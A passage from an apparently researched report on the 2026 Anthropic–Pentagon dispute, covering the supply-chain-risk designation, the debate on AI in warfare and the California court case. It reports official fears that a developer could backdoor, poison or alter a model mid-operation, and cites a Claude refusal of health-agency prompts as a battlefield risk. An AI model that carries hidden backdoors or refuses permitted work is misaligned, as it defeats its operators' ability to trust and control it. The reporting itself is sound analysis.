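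OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, which let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. In return, OpenAI could build technical safeguards into its systems. It would also provide its models only through the cloud, which it said ruled out autonomous weapons because they would need to run the model on board. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and rejected it as inadequate. One possible weakness is that a model in the cloud could still choose a drone's targets while the drone was connected.

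OpenAI claimed it had obtained all the safety terms Anthropic wanted, and more. In a memo to his staff that evening, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI revised its contract within days, and on 7 March one of its senior robotics engineers, Caitlin Kalinowski, announced her resignation. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

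If OpenAI did get protections equivalent to those the Pentagon had denied Anthropic, the dispute was largely about which company asked for them. Frenkel and colleagues' sources said that Michael preferred Altman to Amodei. But a company that controls its own safeguards relies on engineering, whereas Anthropic wanted a binding promise from the customer. Michael could accept engineered safeguards without conceding that a supplier may restrict lawful military uses by contract.

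### The designation and the "very close" email

Hegseth had announced the designation before his staff had done the paperwork. On Monday 2 March, Michael finished his four-page memorandum giving the reasons for it. The next day the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed it.

Hegseth used two statutes. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) applies only to the Pentagon and concerns national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) is part of a 2018 law on procurement security. Using it can also start an interagency process that ends with a company being excluded from supply chains across the government. Challenges to Hegseth's use of these statutes went to two different courts.

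On the morning of Wednesday 4 March, before Anthropic knew that Hegseth had signed the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. He thanked him for being fast and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He added that he hoped the new wording would work, because he was running out of time. Anthropic received the notices, dated 3 March, later that day. According to its appeal brief, the company did not see the reasoning behind them until 19 March, when it was already in court.

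The California court found it difficult to reconcile Michael's email with his memorandum of two days earlier, which had called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable risk. His remark about time suggests that he may have known the notices were about to go out and hoped to finish a deal first. That would make much more sense if he regarded the designation as a way to pressure Anthropic than if he thought the company might sabotage American forces.

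Amodei's memo to his staff leaked on the same Wednesday. Semafor reported that he called Trump a petty dictator in it, and that the administration's fury encouraged officials to carry out their threat. The leak could not have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before, but it might have affected the decision to send the notices or ended any remaining chance of the deal that Michael had called close.

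On 5 March Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised for the memo's tone and said he had written it within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth. He said the letter he had received was much narrower than Hegseth's post and affected customers only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. He also mentioned "productive conversations" with the department over the previous several days. Michael then wrote on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

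The Pentagon's chief information officer sent the removal order the same day. It gave every part of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. The prohibition also applied to contracts with the defence industry. But on All-In on 6 March, Michael described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced a week earlier. He did not want Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons for him, but said Boeing could "have at it" if it wanted to use Claude to build commercial jets.

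### The grounds in the Michael memo

The California court found that Michael's memorandum contained the government's entire rationale for its actions against Anthropic. He dated it three days after Hegseth's announcement, so it can show how the Pentagon justified the decision but is weaker evidence of why Hegseth made it. The department's records identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before that date.

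Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat, starting when Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law did. He gave five other reasons for considering it a threat.

Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors. The government later backed away from most of this and argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with a model before delivery. On All-In, Michael worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose. Testers could conceivably miss that, but any AI company could do it, and the government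 conceded in court that Claude itself was no riskier than other models.

Michael also warned of drift, saying Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This is the weakest of the technical grounds, since a deployed copy of Claude does not change. A replacement model might well do some jobs worse than the old one, but the court found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss this.

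The claim that Anthropic wanted an approval role goes back to the 4 December meeting and the call that its leaders allegedly wanted before making an exception to their limits. Michael wrote that the company "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". This seems to have mattered a great deal to Hegseth, who had complained of a veto to Amodei in person and in his post. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

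Michael's complaint about **hostility in the press** was that Anthropic had exploited good-faith talks for its own public relations and "opted to publicly spat" with the department. Amodei had argued his case in public, but so had Pentagon officials, who had been threatening the company through reporters since mid-February. A source told Axios that month that senior defence officials had long been frustrated with Anthropic and "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight". This ground did the government the most damage in California, where the judge read it as evidence that officials were punishing the company for what it had said.

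**The questioning of a use during operations** came last and almost certainly referred to the exchange with Palantir about the Caracas raid. By the time Michael wrote, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

### How far the report caused the break

The dispute over the "any lawful use" clause was months old when the Journal published its story, and all the formal demands in these three weeks concerned that clause. Hegseth's ultimatum was about lawful uses, and the final hours of negotiation were about commercial data on Americans. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned Venezuela in his post. Frenkel and colleagues attribute the collapse instead to different philosophies of AI and men "who did not like one another". The Washington appeals court called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus for the determination" in its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy quoted.

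Others think the administration wanted a reason to break with Anthropic and would have found one anyway. A person familiar with the military's work with AI companies told The Washington Post, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that the administration and Republicans were looking for ways to get rid of Anthropic "once and for all". Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said the Pentagon seemed to dislike the company's "general political vibe".

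The strongest evidence that the raid mattered is Michael's statement, reported by Ma, that news of the executive's question produced a "whoa moment for the whole leadership". He was explaining the blacklisting a week after it happened, when fear for soldiers' lives sounded like a better reason for it than a quarrel over contract terms. But others also treated the episode as important. Hegseth brought it up on 24 February, and officials told the Post that it and the missile question were the two flashpoints. A senior Pentagon official even told CBS News that the dispute had "nothing to do with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons", which is hard to believe given what the negotiators spent the following Friday discussing.

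The Journal's report gave officials an occasion to complain publicly about the question to Palantir, which they probably knew about before 13 February. A senior official told Axios about the question only after the stories on Claude's use in the raid had appeared, and the first published threat of the supply chain label followed within days. Earlier articles had made the contract dispute public, but a disagreement over a clause became much easier to present as a danger to troops once there was a real raid to point to.

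Amodei's public refusal cannot explain why officials made their threat, because they had been making it for ten days before he published the refusal. The refusal angered them and may have persuaded them to carry out the threat. The raid and the publicity around it better explain the threat, but they cannot have made a settlement impossible, because Michael was still trying to reach one on 4 March.

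Without the raid, Anthropic would probably still have faced a choice by early July, Hegseth's deadline for putting the clause into AI contracts. The Pentagon could then have let the agreement lapse and bought from someone else. Ball thought cancelling the contract was the obvious solution even in late February. The disagreement existed before the raid, but the raid and the Journal's report probably help explain why the confrontation came so early and why Hegseth chose to punish the company.

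## Reactions abroad and the debate on AI in warfare

Commentators outside the United States often accepted the Journal's report as fact and asked what it meant that a language model had helped American soldiers seize a foreign president. Their wording could differ sharply from Washington's, as when Christou wrote in The Guardian on 14 February of an operation to "kidnap" Maduro. *Inteligencia artificial*, from the Spanish-language podcast El hilo, told listeners that AI was already a weapon and that the United States had used it first in Venezuela.

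The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, logged the raid in its public monitor of harm involving AI, under the title *US Military Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Venezuela Raid Targeting Maduro* (OECD, 2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which dates the raid to January 2024, two years too early. The OECD warns readers not to take such entries as its official view.

The most likely guess is that Claude did only office work in the raid. If so, some of the arguments that followed become much weaker, though others hardly depend on what it did.

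### Who answers for a killing

When a soldier shoots the wrong person, investigators can ask what the soldier saw and what the commander ordered. The investigation is harder if both relied on an AI model's answer, because neither may know why the model gave it.

On 26 February, five scholars at Dutch, British, Danish and Australian universities cited the reported use of Claude in the raid as a reason to look harder at decision-support systems, which advise the people who decide whether to use force but do not fire anything themselves. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), they argued that such systems influence targeting and planning in ways that outsiders can hardly audit afterwards, and that diplomats have given them much less attention than autonomous weapons.

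The lawyer Efthimia Bechrakis applied the point to criminal trials on 5 April. International criminal law looks for a guilty individual, usually a political leader, a commander or the person who carried out the attack. But Bechrakis (2026) points out in *Code of War* that a wrongful death may be caused partly by training data or a design choice, made long before by people who knew nothing about the target. Bechrakis does not think this requires a new body of law, because courts could apply the existing tests of control, knowledge and foreseeability to people further up the chain, including designers.

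Yashweer Singh, a policy researcher who wrote in the Indian news site The Wire after the blacklisting, notes that international law treats the acts of a country's armed forces as the acts of that country. If the raid broke the law, the United States is still responsible whatever software its officers used, though the use of a model can make it harder to tell which individuals are to blame.

Singh also suggests that a developer might share responsibility under Article 16 of the UN-drafted rules on state responsibility. That article covers a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act, so it would not apply to Anthropic directly. Any similar charge against the company would also have to show that it knew what was happening. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June he did not know what part Claude had played in a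 strike that killed 120 children at a school in Iran. Not knowing might be a good legal defence, but it also supports the critics' complaint that the people best placed to explain a model's mistakes may never hear about them.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), Rosa Villar, who researches AI targeting at the University of Aberdeen, makes a useful distinction for assessing the raid, between tools that show information and tools that generate targets. A tool of the first kind might, for example, give an officer a drone image of a man on a roof and a transcript of his phone calls, and the officer would have to work out whether he is a guard or a neighbour. A tool of the second kind compares the man's phone records and movements with a pattern and puts him on a list of targets. An officer may still have to approve the list, but approval is mostly a formality when the officer knows little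 about the man.

The distinction matters because how international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces may fight, applies often depends on context. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Villar argues that an officer can judge this from well-presented information but not from a ready-made target.

By that test, Claude would have left human judgement intact if it had only translated an intercept or summarised the guards' routine at Maduro's compound. The claim that it blurred responsibility for the deaths in Caracas therefore holds only if it proposed targets or did something close to it. A weaker version of the claim could still hold, because a summary can leave out the one report that mentions a family living next door, but that would be much like an ordinary intelligence failure. If the analysts kept the original documents,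 investigators could compare them with what Claude wrote.

Singh thinks Claude was probably used to plan or to compile information, which fits the evidence. But he also groups the raid with cases in which human supervisors can monitor an AI system without properly evaluating each answer, and nothing published about the raid supports that.

Campaigners go further and reject the idea that a human in charge solves the problem. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* was signed by 137 organisations, including Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and by dozens of Google employees. It dates from 15 June 2026, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. The signatories fear that officers will "rubber-stamp" targets because the software produces them so quickly and looks objective. American rights groups had made a similar point in their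 March court brief. One of their lawyers, Sadaf Doost, said in Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026) that faster killing threatened human life "even without full autonomy".

The joint statement discusses Claude's reported role in the war in Iran and the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but not the raid. To support its argument about speed, it cites reports that Israel and the United States struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran in 48 hours. That argument applies poorly to the Caracas raid, whose planners had months to study one man. The statement also makes a broader demand that would cover office work. It says companies should not sell militaries language models for use in military decision-making, even for non-lethal purposes, until the militaries can guarantee real human control and accountability.

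### "Any lawful use" when the law is in dispute

The main legal objection to the raid is that it broke the UN Charter, which forbids countries from using force against each other's territory or political independence. The two recognised exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and authorisation by the Security Council. The Council had not authorised the raid, and most international lawyers do not count drug trafficking as an armed attack. A New York indictment does not entitle American forces to arrest someone in Caracas without Venezuela's consent.

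*Caribes 14*, a volume from the Latin American social science network CLACSO, describes research by Claudia Marín and Alejandro Rosés on the region's varied reactions to the intervention. Some governments and regional bodies said very little. Other politicians, social movements and academics called it a flagrant breach of international law and a dangerous precedent for the sovereignty of poorer countries. Their criticism concerned the raid as a whole and had little to do with AI.

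Rubio gave Washington's answer on the day of the raid, calling it an arrest. As Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) note in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, the administration has also argued that the US constitution leaves some decisions about force in Venezuela to the president, without oversight by Congress. These are mostly points about American law, and an operation that a president has the constitutional power to order may still violate the charter.

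Letting the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use" raises the question of who decides what is lawful, which Dorsey and colleagues ask in their second article, published on 2 March. If the executive judges its own compliance and other countries stay mostly silent, they write, the boundary becomes "entirely elastic and politically contingent". They had in mind both the Venezuela operation and the bombing of Iran, which the United States and Israel had just begun, and they considered both illegal.

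This argument does not depend on Claude having chosen any targets. If the raid was an illegal use of force, an analyst who used Claude to work out Maduro's habits helped prepare it, however harmless the task looked. Under the Pentagon's clause, officials would reply that the raid was lawful, and the supplier would have no other term to invoke.

But the objection also applies to Anthropic's terms. Neither restriction depends on whether an operation is legal under international law, and the reported use probably complied with the company's rules. Someone who thinks the raid was a crime has only slightly more reason to trust Anthropic's contract than the clause the company refused to sign.

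The clause still holds the Pentagon to the laws Congress passes, including those on spying, and Americans can sometimes go to court to enforce them. It offers much less to Venezuelans, whose main protection against a raid is the charter.

China's defence ministry objected to "using AI as a tool to violate the sovereignty of other nations". Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, was responding to a reporter who asked on 11 March about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and what the reporter called the extensive use of AI tools against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang also objected to giving algorithms power over life and death, and warned that the disaster in *The Terminator*, an American film about machines that turn on humanity, could become real. The ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* gives his reply in Chinese and English.

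If Claude had only translated phone calls, Jiang's point about sovereignty would still hold, but his point about algorithms deciding who dies would not. He did not name Claude or Anthropic, and he did not discuss the Chinese military's own use of AI. In the English text, he also says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, a commitment missing from the Chinese version. *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, attributed the claim of extensive use to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Journal's sources had said only that the military used Claude.

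### Depending on American suppliers

The blacklisting was perhaps more worrying for America's allies than the raid. In an article of 26 February, when Hegseth had only threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, Dorsey and colleagues warned that the effects could spread abroad. Britain and other European countries have large contracts with American firms such as Amazon Web Services, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, all three of which relied on Claude in some of their defence work. If such a firm had to remove Claude from its American products, it might not want to maintain a separate version for Britain, which could then lose software it was happy with because of a dispute it had no part in.

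The scholars had in mind a designation that would force contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Anthropic reads the designation Hegseth signed more narrowly, and on that reading Palantir could keep the model in the products it sells to other governments. But a foreign defence ministry still has good reason to worry about a supplier whose government can threaten to ruin the company and carry out part of the threat within days.

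Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that Washington risked politicising technology worldwide by making companies put national security ahead of ethics or face sanctions. *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026) also reports his fear that the line between commercial and military products would blur until security reviews became "purely cosmetic". China has an interest in discouraging foreign buyers from choosing American technology, and a Chinese supplier would be just as exposed to pressure from Beijing. These points don't make Jiang's warning wrong, but they weaken it as a reason to buy Chinese technology instead.

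These concerns about supply would be the same even if the Journal's report were false, because the designation itself showed what Washington could do to a supplier.

A second kind of dependence is more relevant to the raid. Dorsey and colleagues note that Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans presumably still allows mass surveillance of everyone else. An ally that buys Claude is therefore buying from a company whose known military terms don't give the ally's citizens equivalent protection, while American agencies may use the same model to read about the ally's officials.

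El hilo's presenters asked their guest, the Spanish writer Marta Peirano, what it means for Latin Americans to live in a world where AI can decide who suffers violence. The available evidence does not show that AI made such a decision in Caracas. But summarising documents is enough for surveillance. Learning where a president sleeps means reading thousands of messages, and a language model can do much of that reading. On this argument, summarising documents is the possible use of Claude that should trouble foreign governments most.

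### Company rules and treaties

Many critics who sympathised with Anthropic did not want it to set the rules. On 3 March, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the campaign group Human Rights Watch took the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards of its own. It urged the governments meeting in Geneva that week to strengthen a draft treaty on autonomous weapons. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. After roughly a decade of talks, they still disagree about definitions and about whether they need binding rules.

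According to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth's January strategy also appears to have dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If so, the Pentagon can change its internal rules as quickly as a company can. Dorsey and colleagues noted that on 24 February, during the dispute, Anthropic had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its commitments on managing catastrophic risks.

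Singh calls it alarming that corporate safety teams make important choices about modern warfare without a democratic mandate, a treaty or judicial review. He also thinks the blacklisting showed how weak those choices are, because Anthropic's limits did not bind the government once it found them unacceptable. The signatories of the June statement concluded from the same events that if a company has little say after signing a military contract, it should consider how the customer may misuse the product before signing.

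Dorsey and colleagues see a smaller role for company rules, as an extra precaution on top of governments' own legal reviews. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be legal before adopting it. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has its own policy of reviewing weapons. The scholars add that only some countries do such reviews and that their quality varies widely.

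It is also unclear what a reviewer of Claude should examine. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) writes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the same model can draft a marketing email or suggest a quick dinner. Singh argues that the model should count as a means of warfare once it contributes materially to targeting or to intelligence for a lethal operation. By that standard, Claude might qualify even if it only produced summaries, provided planners relied on them for the raid.

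He also says that a one-off review is not enough because models change continuously. But a copy of Claude deployed on a classified network does not change, so a lawyer could review that version. The greater difficulty is that the lawyer would have to anticipate every way officers might use it.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told China Daily that traditional arms control works poorly for AI because inspectors cannot count models as they count missiles, and because companies and armed forces keep their models secret. He wants countries to start by agreeing on meaningful human control over the most dangerous lethal uses, rather than on a total ban, and then to add tiers of rules that others can verify.

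As far as anyone knows, the treaty under discussion in Geneva would not have applied to the raid. The negotiators' working definition covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator. It does not cover summarising documents, or even producing a list of bombing targets if an officer has to approve each one. The critics are right that a usage policy is no substitute for a treaty, but this treaty would not fill the gap that the Caracas report exposed. Dorsey and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they also call for separate international rules on decision support.

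International efforts look equally limited. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggested that other governments would write the rules if the United States would not lead on AI safety, citing the EU's AI Act and an AI summit in Delhi. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Two UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI, in 2024 and 2025, have so far led mainly to more discussion.

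A treaty can give other governments a standard to hold a country to, which they lack when the only rule is in a contract between that country and its supplier. A treaty does not guarantee compliance either, and the raid's critics believe that Washington ignored one, the UN Charter.

### The case for using Claude

Most of those who defended military use of AI in this dispute were Americans, including Amodei. He began his statement of 26 February by saying that he believed deeply in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries.

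One argument for using AI in warfare is that better information saves lives. This argument is strongest if Claude did office work. If two informants had disagreed about which building Maduro was sleeping in, and the model had found a third report that settled the matter, the soldiers would have had fewer doors to break down and perhaps fewer people to shoot. That benefit is plausible, but nobody has shown that anything like it happened, and dozens of people died in the raid. Cheaper and safer raids may also tempt a government to launch more of them.

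The evidence from earlier military AI is discouraging. Project Maven was the Pentagon's first big attempt to use AI to help find targets. Shabibi (2026) reported in *Maven's dawn*, for Airwars on 18 November, that an investigation of its early use in Somalia found no evidence that it reduced harm. The Intercept published the investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The rise in deaths does not prove that the software caused it, since tactics and the rules for strikes can change at the same time, and Maven began years before Claude existed. The investigation still shows that the claim about saving lives needs evidence, and there is none for Caracas.

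Competition with rivals is another reason to use AI in warfare. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the American military's great advantage over China's is its experience of real operations, and that using AI in Venezuela and Iran "just adds to the ledger" (*Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*, 4 March 2026). He added that the gain could shrink if the dispute with Anthropic made it harder for the military to get the best models.

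This argument applies to almost any use of Claude, because staff learn something even from using it to translate intercepts under pressure. Jiang Tianjiao answers that the same reasoning produces an arms race when every government follows it, and that a model's error in battle could escalate a conflict. His warning applies mainly to autonomous weapons. Competition is a good reason to have capable models but a weaker reason to remove the two restrictions, especially when Anthropic says its model is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

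The claim that elected governments should decide how their militaries use AI is harder to dismiss. Amodei was not elected, and a general who has to obey the law should not also have to follow a software company's moral judgments. Singh regrets the outcome but accepts that no sovereign state will let a contractor restrict how it defends itself. Dorsey and colleagues do not want companies to set the standards either.

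Critics reply that one administration should not set the rules for using AI in war alone. An election gives a government authority over its own citizens, but Venezuelans could not vote in the one that put Trump in office. Even within the United States, the argument that an elected government should set the rules assumes that someone can check what it does. Legislators would first have to find out what Claude did. They would have every reason to take an interest if it proposed targets, but few people would expect them to if it only summarised documents.

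Singh proposes that governments publish short summaries of their legal reviews with the secrets removed, and that defence contracts require a record of which version of a model the military used and what the model did. If the Pentagon has such a record for the night of 3 January, a congressional committee could read it in a closed session and learn whether Claude translated phone calls or picked buildings to bomb.

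## The California court finds unlawful retaliation, March to August 2026

Anthropic filed two cases against the government on 9 March 2026, five days after it received Hegseth's notices. It needed two because Hegseth had used two statutes to label the company a supply chain risk. A company must challenge a Section 4713 designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, as Parloff explains in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an account of the California litigation for Lawfare. Anthropic could challenge the Section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court, and it chose the one in San Francisco, where it is based.

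The San Francisco case was the broader of the two because it also covered Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Claude, and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. But a win there would leave the Section 4713 label in place, and the two courts might judge much the same events differently, as happened in September when the Washington court reached the opposite conclusion.

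Anthropic made five claims in California. It said the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving it no chance to respond. It also said that Hegseth had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions, and that other agencies had violated it by cutting the company off. Finally, it argued that Trump had no power to issue his order.

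### The March injunction

The case went to Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, as Huamani notes in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer conceded that he knew of no statute that let Hegseth ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic, and he agreed that the ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said, "I don't know." The government still refused to accept a court order blocking the ban.

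He also agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a military national security system without breaching the designation. That is a strange gap in a measure meant to prevent sabotage, since malicious code in such software could do a lot of harm.

Two days later Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a party that is likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm before the case is decided. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. Lin set a token bond of $100 and delayed the injunction for a week so the government could appeal.

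The judge did not order the Pentagon to use Claude. In the accompanying opinion, she wrote that it was the department's "prerogative to decide what AI product it uses", and that nobody in the case disputed this. The question was whether the government had broken the law by going beyond that choice.

The Justice Department gave notice of an appeal on 2 April, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). But it did not ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, for an emergency stay, so the injunction took effect. Lin later counted the lack of a request against the government, which had complied for five months without identifying any harm. In April, she let the case continue while the appeal and the Washington lawsuit were pending, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026).

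### The government's case

By the summer both sides were asking for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a court can give when the important facts are not in dispute. Anthropic had plenty of outside support, some of it from beyond the administration's usual opponents. *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, had the backing of the libertarian Cato Institute. A group of 149 former judges also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

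James Harlow argued the government's case before Lin on 30 July. According to Parloff, who took notes as he listened, Harlow's main point was that the army can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer followed the specifications, but cannot inspect an AI model in the same way. The developer has privileged access while it trains the model, and could build its own policy views into it as guardrails without telling the Pentagon. The military also needs the latest models, and each new one gives the developer another opportunity to do this. The Pentagon therefore has to trust its AI suppliers more than it trusts the makers of most other equipment, he argued.

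Harlow then listed the Pentagon's reasons for no longer trusting Anthropic. The company had refused to allow all lawful uses and had made the negotiations public, one of its executives had questioned a use of Claude during a military operation, and Amodei had written a hostile memo to his staff. Harlow said that officials may treat what a company says as evidence of what it intends. He also cited Claude's refusal of the health agency's prompts in 2025, because a similar refusal in battle could lead to deaths. On this view, national security officials need not wait for proof of sabotage, and judges should defer to their predictions.

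The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made a simpler argument after Lin's final ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), it agreed that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But it argued that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk for commanders even if it intends no sabotage. Thayer thinks people accountable to voters, not profit-seeking companies, should set the terms of war.

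Much of this is right. If software refuses a soldier's request, the company's good intentions don't help the soldier. The Pentagon also could not get rid of Claude just by ending its own contract with Anthropic, because other contractors had built the model into their products. Harlow's colleagues raised this point in their written arguments. Lin answered that the Michael memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules can also keep a company out of subcontracts.

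The argument about opacity applies to every advanced model, including those the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, added that a saboteur was unlikely to take a public stand over contract terms, and would instead promise whatever the customer wanted and then do the damage quietly.

### Why Lin found retaliation

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in a 59-page order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She first addressed the claim that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company making such a claim has to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have responded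 the same way without the speech.

The government argued that Anthropic had only been negotiating a contract, not engaging in protected speech. Lin replied that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, as the Supreme Court has held, and that Amodei had been arguing in public about how far the government should go in using advanced AI. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people from speaking. Lin based her finding on motive largely on the officials' own written statements, including Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's about its behaviour in the press.

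The government argued more convincingly that it would have acted anyway, because the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause and kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had written about a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. In another filing, the government had said that it feared secret tampering whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that the government would have acted even if Anthropic had signed on 27 February.

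Michael tried to reach a deal after the announcements, and the government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought officials might have been willing to make a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public.

This is probably the part of the ruling most open to challenge. Hegseth's ultimatum offered Anthropic a way out by accepting the clause, and he did not tell Amodei to stop talking. The filing about tampering came months later, after the government had changed its argument, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. However, the refusal alone explains why the Pentagon would want another supplier, but not why Hegseth told every military contractor to cut all ties with Anthropic, or why Trump extended the ban to agencies that have nothing to do with defence.

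The government also wanted Lin to use a more lenient test, named after *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court case. The test gives the government more freedom to respond to what its employees and contractors say, because the government has to run its operations efficiently. Lin held that the test covers decisions such as ending a contract, but not a government-wide ban that also warns other companies away. She added that Anthropic would win under it anyway. She had asked Harlow whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. In her ruling, she cited his refusal to answer yes or no as a sign of where his argument could lead.

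### No notice and no hearing

To win on due process, Anthropic had to show that the government had damaged its reputation and taken away something it had a legal right to. Lin found that the government had done both, by calling the company a potential saboteur in the designation and by ending its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a decision the Washington appeals court had made nine days earlier about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies".

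Unless the matter is urgent, the government has to warn a company before designating it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Anthropic got none of this, and learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. The government said the company could have asked the Pentagon afterwards to reconsider. Lin saw no reason for the hurry, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

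A warning might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to interfere with Claude during an operation, which was what Michael feared most. The Pentagon could then have checked this with the contractors that ran the model.

### What Section 3252 covers, and the question to Palantir

Congress created the power now found in Section 3252 through the defence authorisation act for 2011. It worried that enemies could use the global technology industry to get into military systems, for example through counterfeit parts or malicious code. The statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems without the hearing a contractor would usually get. But the secretary can use this power only to reduce the risk that an "adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

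Michael had written that Anthropic's terms met this definition because they amounted to an "operational veto". Lin held that Congress had been concerned with covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. A contract clause also does not introduce anything into the software. The government therefore had to argue that Anthropic was so hostile that it might turn to sabotage later, and it used the executive's question to Palantir as one of its main pieces of evidence.

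At the July hearing, Lin asked Harlow what the executive's question had been, since the court papers did not explain it. According to Parloff, Harlow replied that the details were not suitable for the public record, but that the executive had questioned whether it was right to use Anthropic's technology in an ongoing operation. Lin asked whether the executive might only have wanted to know if using Claude was a good idea in that situation. Harlow said the record ruled that out. He added that the prime contractor had been concerned that the question was asked at all. He also said that such moral judgements might end up in a future model.

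Mongan answered that one executive had asked another company a question and that nobody had tried to interfere with the operation. He said Anthropic had assured Hegseth in person that it had no interest in interfering. Amodei therefore probably gave his assurance at the meeting of 24 February.

Lin did not accept Harlow's reading of the record. She saw nothing in it to show what had worried the executive or that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and the government did not dispute Amodei's assurance. Lin did not decide what the executive had meant. She held that even if the executive had "questioned" the use, expecting the company to poison its models on that basis was too great a leap. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions" or insisting stubbornly on its terms.

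The government may have had classified evidence that would have made the question look worse. But it chose to defend the designation on its filings, which were all public, and Lin's conclusion is hard to fault on that record.

### Less drastic measures and shifting reasons

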